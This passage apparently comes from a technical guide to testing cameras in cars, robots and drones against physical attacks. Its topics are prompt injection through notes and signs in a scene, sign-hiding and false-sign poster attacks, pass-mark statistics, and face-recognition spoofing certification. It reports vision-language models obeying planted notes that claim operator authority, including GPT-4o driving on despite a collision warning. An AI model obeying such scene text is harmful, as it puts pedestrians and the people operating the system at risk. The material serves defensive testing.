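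In a third study, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. The arm itself did not move. Across twenty different notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, but success varied widely with the type of note. Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the control system or a safety rule worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the task.

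Notes that tried to change the sorting rule worked more often when the operator gave more detailed orders. They failed every time when the operator simply named a basket, but succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator spelled out the whole rule. A team that tests only one phrasing of its own instructions could miss this weakness.

In *ReasonBreak* (2026), clearly worded malicious instructions barely changed the path planned by Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The instructions seem to have been text prompts rather than signs, so a developer would still have to test the effect of signs.

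### A set of signs to test

The team should place each text at the same spot, on the same kind of board:

| Text in the scene | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No board, then a blank board | Normal behaviour | The system errs anyway, or the board distracts it |
| Harmless text, such as a greeting | Normal behaviour | Any text can disturb the decision |
| A command that contradicts the task | Carry on with the task | The system takes orders from strangers |
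| The same command with a claim of authority | Carry on with the task | The system trusts unverified claims |
| The same command in other languages | Carry on with the task | The protection works only in some languages |
| A command beside a visible hazard | Avoid the hazard | Text outweighs what the camera shows |
| A genuine detour sign | Follow it safely | The protection is too strict |

Samarakoon and colleagues used "Have a nice day!" as their harmless note. It never produced the wrong move, which is good evidence that the content of the other notes caused the errors.

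Testers should try each command in several wordings and colours, because one sign's failure to mislead the system proves little. They should also repeat each test, since these models can give different answers to the same image. The signs should be legible at the distance where the product has to decide, under the range of lighting described in the previous section. Signs designed for one camera view are a poor test of the product in use. In the landing task, such signs worked 84% of the time on the view they were made for but 48% on new images, compared with 71% for signs designed for many views.

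The team should also record how long each answer takes. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) deals with scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer. Even a correct answer can come too late, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres each second.

### Telling misreading from obedience

If the product drives towards a pedestrian after passing a sign, the model may have failed to recognise the person, or it may have recognised the person and followed the sign anyway. The first fault calls for better recognition or another sensor. Better recognition won't fix the second fault, and might make it worse by helping the model read the sign.

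To tell whether the model obeyed the sign or failed to recognize the pedestrian, the team can show it the same image in a separate query and ask whether anyone is in the way. If the model reports the pedestrian but had chosen to drive on, it obeyed the sign. If it does not report the pedestrian, the team should check the run with harmless text, in case the sign was blocking the view. If the car stops but the model does not report the pedestrian, the run should still count as a recognition failure, because the car stopped for some other reason.

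Published results include many cases in which a model followed text in the scene. In the corridor test, GPT-4o output a warning that the robot car might collide with something if it moved forward, then a command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In the robot-arm study, the models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks.

A sign can also mislead a model without giving it an order. For example, "Safe to land" can be a false claim that the model may treat as true. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o listed obstacles on a roof when there was no sign, but left them out when the sign was there. The omission doesn't show whether the model missed the obstacles or discounted them, so testers have to ask it about them directly.

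The label "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car causes another kind of error, in which the model misidentifies the car. Such errors are common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites an average drop in accuracy of 26 percentage points across 99 models. The CHAI success rates for tracking and driving therefore measure different weaknesses, and a developer should not average them.

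Studies also count success differently. For false directions, Li and colleagues counted an attack on the glasses as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer without attributing it to the note. Samarakoon's team judged success by the move the model chose, regardless of its explanation. A model that followed false directions and said they came from text in the scene would therefore pass Li's test but fail Samarakoon's.

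The model's written reason is useful for diagnosis but can't verify its action. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 36.9% of ordinary driving clips, the model's written reason also appeared in clips with the opposite outcome, so the same words accompanied both stopping and driving on. The team therefore has to score the planned path as well as the written reason.

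### Four designs and the detour sign

A car that ignored all text would be safe from these attacks but would also drive past a real "road closed" sign, so every design has to deal with both risks.

**Treating scene text as data** means that the model may report what a sign says but takes orders only from the operator. The cheapest version is an added instruction to ignore commands in the scene. A stricter version covers all text before the model receives the image. Samarakoon and colleagues tested both, along with a second query in which the same model checked the plan against the operator's command. These are the attack success rates:

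| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore scene text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second query checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software covers all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers did not test notes written to defeat these defences. Even so, when the operator had stated the sorting rule explicitly, GPT-4o with the added instruction always followed two of the notes they did test. Covering text worked perfectly on a task that required no reading, but it would stop a warehouse robot from reading labels and a car from reading a detour sign.

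One defense tested in the glasses study was a selective filter, which blurs only text that another model rates as a likely attack. In the staircase test, it cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 61.5% to 11.5%. The notes used in that test were instructions on how to answer, which makes them fairly easy to spot. A false "turn left" sign may be harder to spot because it can have exactly the same wording as a real one.

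**Limiting which text may change behaviour** is better suited to roads. A developer might have the system act only on official sign designs, or on signs that match a map. Mobileye told Ismail that its system gives less weight to a new sign if other cars have not followed it. But a genuine detour sign is also new when the first car reaches it, road workers sometimes use handwritten boards, and an attacker can copy an official design. Digital authentication would be stronger, but Burbano and colleagues argue that it works only among a known group of people, such as a household, and not on public streets or in disaster zones.

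**An independent safety check** examines the model's chosen action without needing to know why the model chose it. Mobileye describes a "Guardian" that assesses the main system's plan and can switch to a fallback. For braking, it gives the example of a camera, a radar and a lidar deciding by majority vote. This is more independent than asking the same model twice, because a radar cannot read the sign. The check still allows a real detour if the road is clear. It requires extra hardware and causes some delay and some unnecessary stops. It can also miss harmful decisions that appear physically safe, such as a drone following the wrong car or a vehicle taking a wrong turn.

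**Keeping the model out of the control loop** best protects the vehicle's movement. The model might describe a scene to a remote operator while conventional software drives. But the developer then loses the model's help with unusual situations, which is usually why it was added, and an operator has to be available when the car meets a detour. The model's false advice can still mislead the operator, as it can someone wearing smart glasses.

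The most practical rule for a car is probably that unverified text can suggest a route or a lower speed, but can never justify entering an occupied crossing, exceeding the speed limit or overriding another sensor. The car could then follow most real detours. An attacker could still delay the car or send it the wrong way, so the developer would also need to limit where an unverified sign can send it and how long the sign can delay it.

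## Measuring results and setting a pass mark

A test team that films an altered stop sign during repeated drives can count the images in which the model missed the sign, or the drives in which the car failed to register it. Published attack success rates are usually based on images, but safety depends on whether the car registers the sign during the drive. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the car combines information from its images.

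Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in every image taken from far away but in none taken close up, so it succeeds in 50% of the images. If the car stores every sign it detects, the attack never works, because the car detects the sign in the close images. If a poster instead makes the car detect a false stop sign in the same half of the images, the car stores the false sign and the attack works on every drive.

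The example comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The study is also the best evidence on how published hiding attacks perform against cars that people can buy. Such tests are still unusual. In the survey behind *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 39% of participants focused on testing single modules, such as the recognition model, and 21% tested both modules and whole systems.

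### Four cars, thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested sign recognition in four car models, which they did not name. They chose three published hiding attacks: RP2, from Eykholt's team, and two later ones called SIB and FTE. They prepared each attack on two vision models of their own, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph sign, which made twelve altered signs. They tested one car on only the stop signs, two on only the speed limit signs, and one on both, for a total of 30 combinations of car and altered sign.

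The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. That is 6 successes in 90 runs, or 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against unknown models. FTE's developers had also reported success on a commercial car, but Wang, Xie and colleagues concluded that this result does not generalise.

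The low average understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of that model, so two of the six altered stop signs fooled it every time. An attacker who knew this would use one of those two.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only once they had passed that place, a design the researchers call spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds.

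Storing detected signs in memory makes sense for a driver-assistance system, because a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies. A hiding attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, since a single second of detection can be enough for the car to store the sign. For the same reason, an appearing attack may need to work for only a second.

Memory doesn't fully explain the results. The car that kept no memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that failed did have a memory. Differences between the recognition models must matter too, but the researchers could not examine the software.

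### Deriving the two formulas

Let d be the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, v the car's speed, and t the minimum time the car needs to store a sign in memory. The car travels vt in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(vt) stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign.

A hiding attack has to succeed in all of these stretches. If the stretches are independent, its chance of success is the product of its success rates in each one. Testers usually measure those rates in n equal bands of distance, such as every 5 metres. Each band contains m/n stretches, so its rate f enters the product m/n times:

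SysHA = f₁^(d/nvt) × f₂^(d/nvt) × … × fₙ^(d/nvt)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. Its chance of failing in one stretch is 1 − f, so its chance of succeeding somewhere is:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/nvt) × (1 − f₂)^(d/nvt) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(d/nvt)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the hiding attack works on 3.1% of drives and the appearing attack on 96.9%.

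The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the hiding and appearing versions of SIB as white-box attacks. Measured per image, the hiding version looked three times as effective, at 87.1% against 29.1%. The formulas gave 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

The assumption of independence is questionable. If glare or an awkward angle causes an error in one stretch, it may well cause one in the next. When errors occur together, a hiding attack is more likely to succeed in every stretch, so SysHA may be too low. For the same reason, SysAA may be too high. A maker can use the formulas to choose which attacks to test on a real car, but a low SysHA doesn't prove that the car is safe.

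### The RP2 attack, worked by hand

For the RP2 attack on the detector YOLOv2, Wang, Xie and colleagues give a success rate for each 5-metre band. The same rates appear in an earlier study by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which also shows how often the detector missed an unaltered sign:

| Distance to sign | Missed, unaltered sign | Missed, altered sign |
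|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 49.6% | 56.8% |

For a car that travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and needs one second to memorise a sign, the exponent is 30 ÷ (6 × 13.4 × 1) = 0.373. The six rates for the altered sign multiply to 0.0065, and 0.0065 to the power 0.373 is 0.153, so the attack would hide the sign on about 15% of drives. If the car needed only half a second, the exponent would double and the share would fall to 2.3%.

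The published system-level figure is 6.6%, an average over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and twenty memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. Applying the formula directly to all sixty cases gives about 5%. The published figure is probably higher because the researchers averaged the rates of neighbouring bands when one stretch covered several of them, which raises the product.

The table also shows that the 56.8% includes misses the attack did not cause. The detector missed the unaltered sign in 49.6% of cases because the sign was too far away. The attack added only about 7 percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. SysHA avoids this error because an unaltered sign that the detector always finds within 10 metres scores zero.

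Speed also matters when interpreting the tests on real cars. At 5 mph, a car takes over 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph. The cars with memory therefore had about six times as many chances to store each sign as they would at normal speed. Some of the 28 failed combinations might have done better at higher speeds.

### From the display to the brakes

The signs a car displays on its dashboard don't establish how it will drive. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed altered stop signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controls. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of images. None of the five attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

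The simulated car always had the sign in its tracker before it reached the point where it had to brake. At 30 mph, that point was about 15 metres from the sign. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of images between 15 and 20 metres. However, the simulation dropped detections at random, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, which are harder for a tracker to bridge.

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports another simulation in which speed changed the outcome. One attack caused a violation at 10 mph but failed at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. The other two, RP2 and SIB, never caused a violation.

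The same 2023 paper argues that hiding attacks can still do harm despite these results. The older attacks had failed partly because they weren't designed to stop a car from braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches, and the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%.

Appearing attacks have done better on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like street art to people and like road signs to a detector. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario and moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

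Those runs took place on a sunny afternoon, with speed-limit and "children crossing" posters. At night, in about 80 lux, Ma and colleagues' stop-sign poster fooled a detector in only 47.8% of images. They say that memory in a real car could raise this to 100%. With that rate in each of five stretches, SysAA is 96%, so the claim is plausible, but they did not test it on a car at night.

They also tested in simulation whether a car would stop for the false sign. It stopped every time for their poster and never for SIB, although SIB scores well on SysAA. The car detected SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to make it stop. A team concerned about sudden braking therefore has to measure braking, because SysAA only indicates what the dashboard will show.

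*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) takes this approach with three complete driving systems in a simulator. It scores attacks by measures such as lane infractions and how much of the route the car completes.

### How many runs are enough

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

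p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

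Each of the 28 combinations that never worked on the four cars could have a true success rate of up to 63%. An attack that succeeds three times out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and a car that displayed an unaltered sign three times out of three could have an equally low true recognition rate.

Combining runs helps a little. The car without memory resisted six attacks in three runs each, so if the runs were independent, the upper bound on the attacks' average success rate is 15%. One of the six could still succeed much more often than the others.

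Wang, Xie and colleagues discuss this limitation but draw the wrong conclusion. They argue that they could not calculate significance for a single combination because its three results were identical, and that identical results confirm the hypothesis by themselves. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula does fail when an event never happens. But the bound above doesn't need variation, and it shows that three runs can establish little.

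Wang, Xie and colleagues had a better, practical reason for stopping at three runs. Testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and they estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change. A company with a covered hall, or several afternoons with similar light, has less reason to stop at three. According to the team, earlier researchers had tried each attack on a commercial car only once.

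In a test of how the car behaves on a drive, the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of images. Four hundred images from one approach count as one run because they share the same light, angle and camera settings. Likewise, 30 runs with one printed sign show only how well that print works, and the next print made by the same method may work better.

### Working back from the harm

A pass mark is the highest attack success rate that the maker will accept, counted per encounter and at system level. It should follow from the harm that a failure causes. Let E be the number of stop signs that the fleet passes in a year, a the share of them that someone has altered, p the attack success rate, and h the chance that a success injures someone. The expected number of injuries per year is:

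R = E × a × p × h

If a fleet has 500,000 cars and each passes 1,000 stop signs a year, E is 500 million. If someone has altered one in 10 million of the signs the cars pass, the fleet encounters 50 altered signs a year. If one missed stop sign in 50 leads to an injury, an attack that always worked would injure one person a year. A maker willing to accept one injury in 50 years would need p to be at most 2%. To support that limit, it would need 149 test runs without a successful attack. These inputs are invented, and a real maker would have to justify each of its own.

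The chance of an attack is the weakest input, because nobody has good data on it. If it were ten times higher, the pass mark would fall to 0.2% and the maker would need 1,497 clean runs. The chance also changes over time, because attackers react to what works.

An annual average also hides how an attack can concentrate the risk in one place. Suppose 200 cars of this model pass one altered sign before anyone removes it. If p is 2%, about four of them miss it, and the expected number of injuries is 0.08. One such sign every four years produces the same annual average as before, but people who live near that junction might not accept a roughly 8% chance of an injury there. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a pass mark of 0.25%.

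If the threat analysis rates an attack as highly feasible, the maker should probably assume it will happen and set the pass mark by the harm one altered sign could cause. The likelihood of an attack is then useful mainly for deciding which attacks to test first.

Appearing attacks need a separate pass mark. If the system remembers signs it has detected, a poster that fools the camera for a second can put a false sign on the dashboard, so a maker that relies on the camera alone may never get the rate of false signs down to 2%. The maker may do better to set the mark for hard braking and require a map or another sensor to agree before the car brakes. That lowers both h and p, and a lower h allows a looser mark for the camera.

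### Judging the worst condition

The pass mark should apply to the worst case within the product's stated operating conditions, because an attacker can choose the place, time and pattern. An average failure rate of 6.67% across four cars would meet a 10% mark, even though one of the cars missed the same altered sign all three times.

This makes testing more expensive. The plan described earlier calls for 30 runs in each of the 12 worst combinations of light, distance, speed and surface. Thirty clean runs support a mark of about 10% in each condition but provide very little evidence for a mark of 2%.

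Strict rules can also reject good products. Suppose attacks have a true success rate of 0.1% in all 12 conditions, one-twentieth of a 2% pass mark. If the product must get through 149 runs in every condition without a successful attack, it still has an 83% chance of failing in at least one condition. Allowing one successful attack per condition reduces that chance to about 25%, but the team then needs 236 runs in each condition to support the same pass mark, or 2,832 in total.

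Most companies will not drive that many runs. They can instead replay recorded approaches through the complete software on a test bench, and use track runs to check that the bench gives the same results. The team should set the pass rule before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to dismiss a successful attack as a faulty run, or to keep testing until the figures look acceptable.

### The unattacked result belongs beside it

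A pass mark for attacks needs a matching one for ordinary signs, tested in the same light, at the same distances and speeds, and with the same software version. Otherwise, a camera would pass every test for attacks that create false stop signs if it never reported stop signs at all, and every test for attacks that hide real ones if it reported them everywhere.

Without a comparison to the unaltered sign, a detector that recognizes signs only at close range can make an attack look dangerous, as with RP2. A useful report would give the number of attacked runs and successes in the worst condition, the upper bound, and the same figures for the unaltered sign.

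### Who should set the mark

The maker knows most of what the calculation needs, including the car's braking distance, its other sensors and how it uses its map. The same camera error may be harmless in one car and fatal in another, so a single pass mark for all cars would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A maker can also revise its pass mark within weeks of a new attack, while an international regulation takes years to change.

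But the maker also pays for the tests and loses sales if the product fails. It can tilt the whole calculation in its favour by choosing a low estimate for the chance of an attack, and buyers can't check the estimate. The four cars included models from leading US brands, and the public had no way to tell which one was vulnerable.

The strongest argument for having a regulator set the pass mark is that the public should decide R, the acceptable number of injuries, because a cyclist at the junction bears the risk without having bought the car. A regulator can also make results comparable by requiring the same confidence level and counting method. However, a fixed test gives makers a reason to train for it, and a mark that most cars can already meet may discourage them from doing better.

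Dividing the work between the regulator and the maker seems better than giving it all to either one. The regulator would set the tolerable risk, the confidence level and the form of the report. An independent laboratory would choose some of the test patterns and keep them secret until the day of the test. The maker would derive a pass mark for each function and justify it to the approval authority. Independent laboratories already test face recognition against fixed limits, and European approval authorities have a database for sharing the performance levels they apply. The authorities could begin by recording how many runs each maker carried out and how many of the attacks succeeded.

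## How face recognition is tested against physical attacks

Laboratories test face recognition against physical attacks as a routine service. Staff enrol a volunteer on a phone or an identity-checking app, hold up fakes of that person's face (printed photos, screens and masks), and count how often the product accepts them. Nobody appears to offer comparable certification for the cameras in cars, drones or robots, although some of the methods would work for those cameras too.

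The biometrics industry uses the term "presentation attack" for showing a fake to the sensor. The attacker usually wants the product to accept the fake as a particular person, so each trial has a clear result.

### Two error rates, and a separate result for each fake

ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, is the international standard for testing these attacks and reporting the results. It groups fakes by how they are made, so printed photos, videos on a screen and paper masks belong to different groups. The standard calls each fake a "presentation attack instrument" and each group a "species".

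BioID's *Liveness Detection Certification, FIDO Certification and PAD Evaluations* (2020), a vendor's guide, explains the two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the product mistakes for a live person. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that it mistakes for fakes:

APCER for one instrument = attacks taken for a live person ÷ all attacks with that instrument

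BPCER = live people taken for fakes ÷ all presentations by live people

A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a product that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER.

Both rates concern only the liveness check, which decides whether a real person is in front of the camera. A complete product also compares the face with the enrolled user. iBeta, a US test laboratory, describes the measure for the whole product, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022). Android's spoof acceptance rate is similar. Google (2018) introduced it because the older error rates were based on random inputs and did not cover deliberate attempts to get in. A phone that accepts only one stranger in 50,000 might still unlock for a photo of its owner.

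Suppose a laboratory tries ten instruments 100 times each. The product rejects nine every time but accepts the tenth, a paper mask, in 40 attempts. The average acceptance rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%, but the rate for the mask is 40%. Adding ten more instruments that never work would halve the average without making the product any safer. An attacker who knows about the mask will use it every time, and would have about a 92% chance of getting in within five independent attempts. The laboratory has to report results for each instrument separately to show this weakness.

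### What a product has to achieve

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark. If a supplier says a laboratory tested its product to the standard, the buyer still has to ask which fakes the laboratory used, how often it tried them and what limit it applied.

Certification schemes add those details. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, certifies both biometric sign-in and remote identity checks, in which someone takes a selfie to be compared with their passport or licence photo. Its accredited laboratories follow *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as the active version for face verification. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets out Google's limits for phone makers.

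| Scheme | Limit for any one instrument | Limit across all instruments | Minimum attempts per instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | None | 150 |
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | None | 150 |
| FIDO Alliance, remote identity check | 7% | 4% | 150 |
| Android Class 3 (strongest) | 40%, with 7% strongly recommended | 7% | 100 |
| Android Class 2 | 40%, with 20% strongly recommended | 20% | 100 |
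| Android Class 1 | 40%, with 30% strongly recommended | 30% | 100 |

The product that accepts the paper mask would fail at every FIDO level. It could still meet Android's Class 3 spoofing limits, which allow up to 20% across the harder fakes, including paper masks. If five of the ten instruments were in that group, the product's rate for the group would be 8%.

Some specialists consider even a 7% limit too generous and wanted one nearer 1% for the top class, according to *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Repeated attempts weaken the limit. The FIDO Alliance allows at most five tries in a remote identity check, and at 7% per try an attacker would succeed about 30% of the time if the tries were independent.

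The FIDO test uses 14 types of fake, with one of each type for each of 15 volunteers. The laboratory tries each of these 210 fakes ten times, for a total of 2,100 attacks. Six types, such as a printed photo, are Level A, which means a layman can prepare them within a day. The other eight, such as a paper mask, are Level B, which means they take up to a week and some skill to prepare. The laboratory has to tailor four of the Level B types to the product's technology.

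A product meets the 7% limit if it accepts no more than 10 of the 150 attacks with each instrument. Accepting 10 is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to about 11% at the 95% confidence level, and the real uncertainty is larger because ten attempts with one mask are not independent. The FIDO Alliance applies its limits for ordinary error rates to an upper confidence bound, but it applies the attack limit to the measured rate. It expects companies to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance.

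Android's minimum for testing face recognition against physical attacks is ten people with ten attempts each, but its guidance recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points. According to Android's table, achieving that margin takes 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours for ten people.

Under the guidance, the tester must also find the position where the fake unlocks the phone most reliably, and use it for the counted attempts. To find it, the tester holds the fake 20 to 80 centimetres from the phone and moves it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees. The FIDO requirements call only for natural variation between attempts.

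The schemes also count attempts differently when the product doesn't respond. Suppose a product accepts 10 of 150 attacks, rejects 90 and fails to register a face in the other 50. The FIDO method counts all 150, giving an acceptance rate of 6.7%, while Android's leaves out the 50 and gives 10%. A car maker would have the same choice about drives in which the camera never had a clear view of the sign.

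The FIDO Alliance publishes some results on its *FIDO Certified Products* page. One product for remote identity checks, by iProov, accepted none of the attacks. Another, by Candour, accepted 1.76%, which would be 37 attacks out of 2,100. Since each instrument is limited to 10 attacks, at least four instruments would have succeeded at least once, but the listing doesn't identify them. The laboratory's report gives the rate for the most successful instrument, but only the vendor may share that report with buyers.

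### NIST's evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares algorithms but does not certify them. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested software that checks ordinary two-dimensional images for signs of a fake, without requiring the user to do anything. They ran 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, according to a vendor's press release on GuruFocus. All the algorithms tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect evasion, in which people disguise themselves to avoid recognition.

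To compare algorithms fairly, NIST held one error rate at 1% and reported the other. According to Paravision's *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, NIST published these results for each type of attack and gave no overall score.

Results varied widely with the type of fake. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one vendor's algorithm had an APCER near zero for printed photos and screen replays. Against realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms kept wrongful rejections of genuine users below 5%, which Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* treats as the limit for practical use. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved the results.

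These figures describe software from 2023 working on recorded images and don't apply to a phone with a depth sensor or its own infrared lamp. A more recent test for the US Department of Homeland Security covered 12 passive systems and six active ones, which ask the user to do something. Performance again varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

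### Attacks that change only the light

In 2020 Nguyen, Arora and colleagues used an ordinary webcam and projector to cast computed patterns onto an attacker's face, either to impersonate someone or to avoid recognition. They tested the attack with 50 people on two open-source systems and one commercial one, and found all three systems vulnerable to some extent.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, attacked face recognition systems using only a printed portrait and a coloured light, such as a smart bulb. Their black-box attack, AdvColor, uses only the system's final decision. It needs far fewer queries than most such attacks because it only has to find three numbers for the lamp's colour, rather than thousands for a pixel pattern. The attack passed the liveness check in over 96% of cases and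 the whole system, including the face match, in 88%.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, who considered crude but easy attacks more dangerous than invisible ones. At an unattended door, nobody would notice a green portrait. The attack is less of a threat to a camera that uses infrared light from its own lamp, since a coloured bulb adds little infrared light.

Certification covers lighting only in part. The FIDO Alliance requires a genuine user's ten attempts to vary, and suggests changing the lighting, pose and expression, but it doesn't require the laboratory to vary the light during attacks. If a product switches to an infrared camera in the dark, the laboratory must test that configuration too. Android's protocol suggests varying the light while looking for the weakest point. It excludes attacks that use LEDs or computed patterns, though it describes future success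 with such attacks as plausible. A buyer worried about coloured lamps therefore has to order a separate test for them.

### Fakes outside the test set

A certified product may still accept a fake that the laboratory never tried. The FIDO scheme doesn't require tests with silicone masks or 3D-printed faces, which it places in a third, harder level. NIST's results suggest that good silicone masks would defeat many products that reject photos. Cao and colleagues cite researchers who got past Apple's Face ID with modified glasses, which appear on neither scheme's list of face fakes.

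The number of instruments can also make a test look more varied than it is. Under the FIDO rules, photos from two printer models can count as two instruments, although the FIDO Alliance must approve the laboratory's selection. The laboratory also gives the vendor its recipes well before the test, so the vendor can tune the product to them. NIST kept some of its attack types secret to prevent this, according to ID R&D, a vendor that took part.

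This evidence limits what a buyer can conclude from a certificate, though it doesn't show how often certified products fail in use. A product that passes resists the fakes that almost anyone could make from a social media photo, but the buyer can't assume that it resists a determined attacker with a month to prepare. The test set also has to keep up with new attack methods, and the FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to it in 2023.

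### Why face recognition has these tests and cars do not

Companies had a strong financial incentive to test face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication with BiometricPrompt*, Google stopped weak biometrics from approving payments, so a phone maker with poor face unlock lost a feature that customers wanted. Banks that check identities remotely can lose money to each successful fake, so they have reason to ask suppliers for test results. The tests are also fairly cheap to run. The security company IOActive (2022) describes a set-up with a plain background, a chair facing a window, a lamp and a tripod.

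Cars, drones and robots lack some of these conditions:

| Condition | Face unlock | Car | Drone | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed by a failure | The owner or a bank | Often someone who did not buy the car | People below, or the operator | The operator and its staff |
| Distance to the object | 20–80 cm | A few metres to over 100 | Changes in every direction | Usually a few metres |
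| What the product can do if unsure | Ask for a PIN | Slow down, with some risk from behind | Hover, while the battery lasts | Usually stop |
| What the attacker can use | A likeness of one person | Almost any pattern, object or light | Almost any pattern, object or light | The same, but site access limits who can place it |

The choice of fakes is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A laboratory can cover the cheap ways of faking a face with photos, screens and masks, because the fake has to resemble its victim. A pattern that hides a stop sign can look like anything, so 14 examples would cover far less of what an attacker might try.

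A vehicle laboratory could still report each attack separately and search for the worst angle before counting. It could also copy a check that both schemes make on their fakes. Under Android's rules, a fake counts only if it would get past the product with the liveness check missing or switched off. Similarly, a laboratory testing road signs could show that an altered sign fools a comparable camera without the defence. Otherwise, a car could pass because the tester had printed a bad sticker.

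Warehouse robots are the easiest place to start, since the buyer bears much of the loss and the robot can usually stop. The first limit wouldn't have to be strict. A FIDO draft from January 2018 allowed a single attack instrument to succeed in almost half of attempts, provided most of the others stayed below 20%. By August 2020, the limit was 7%.

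## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

A company can stop a physical attack at the lens, in the recognition model, in the tracking software, or at the brakes. Each defence works against only some attacks and has drawbacks, such as a darker picture, slower processing or needless braking. Defences also tend to look more effective in published results than they are, because many testers never try an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the defence by someone who knows how it works.

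### Filters and exposure control

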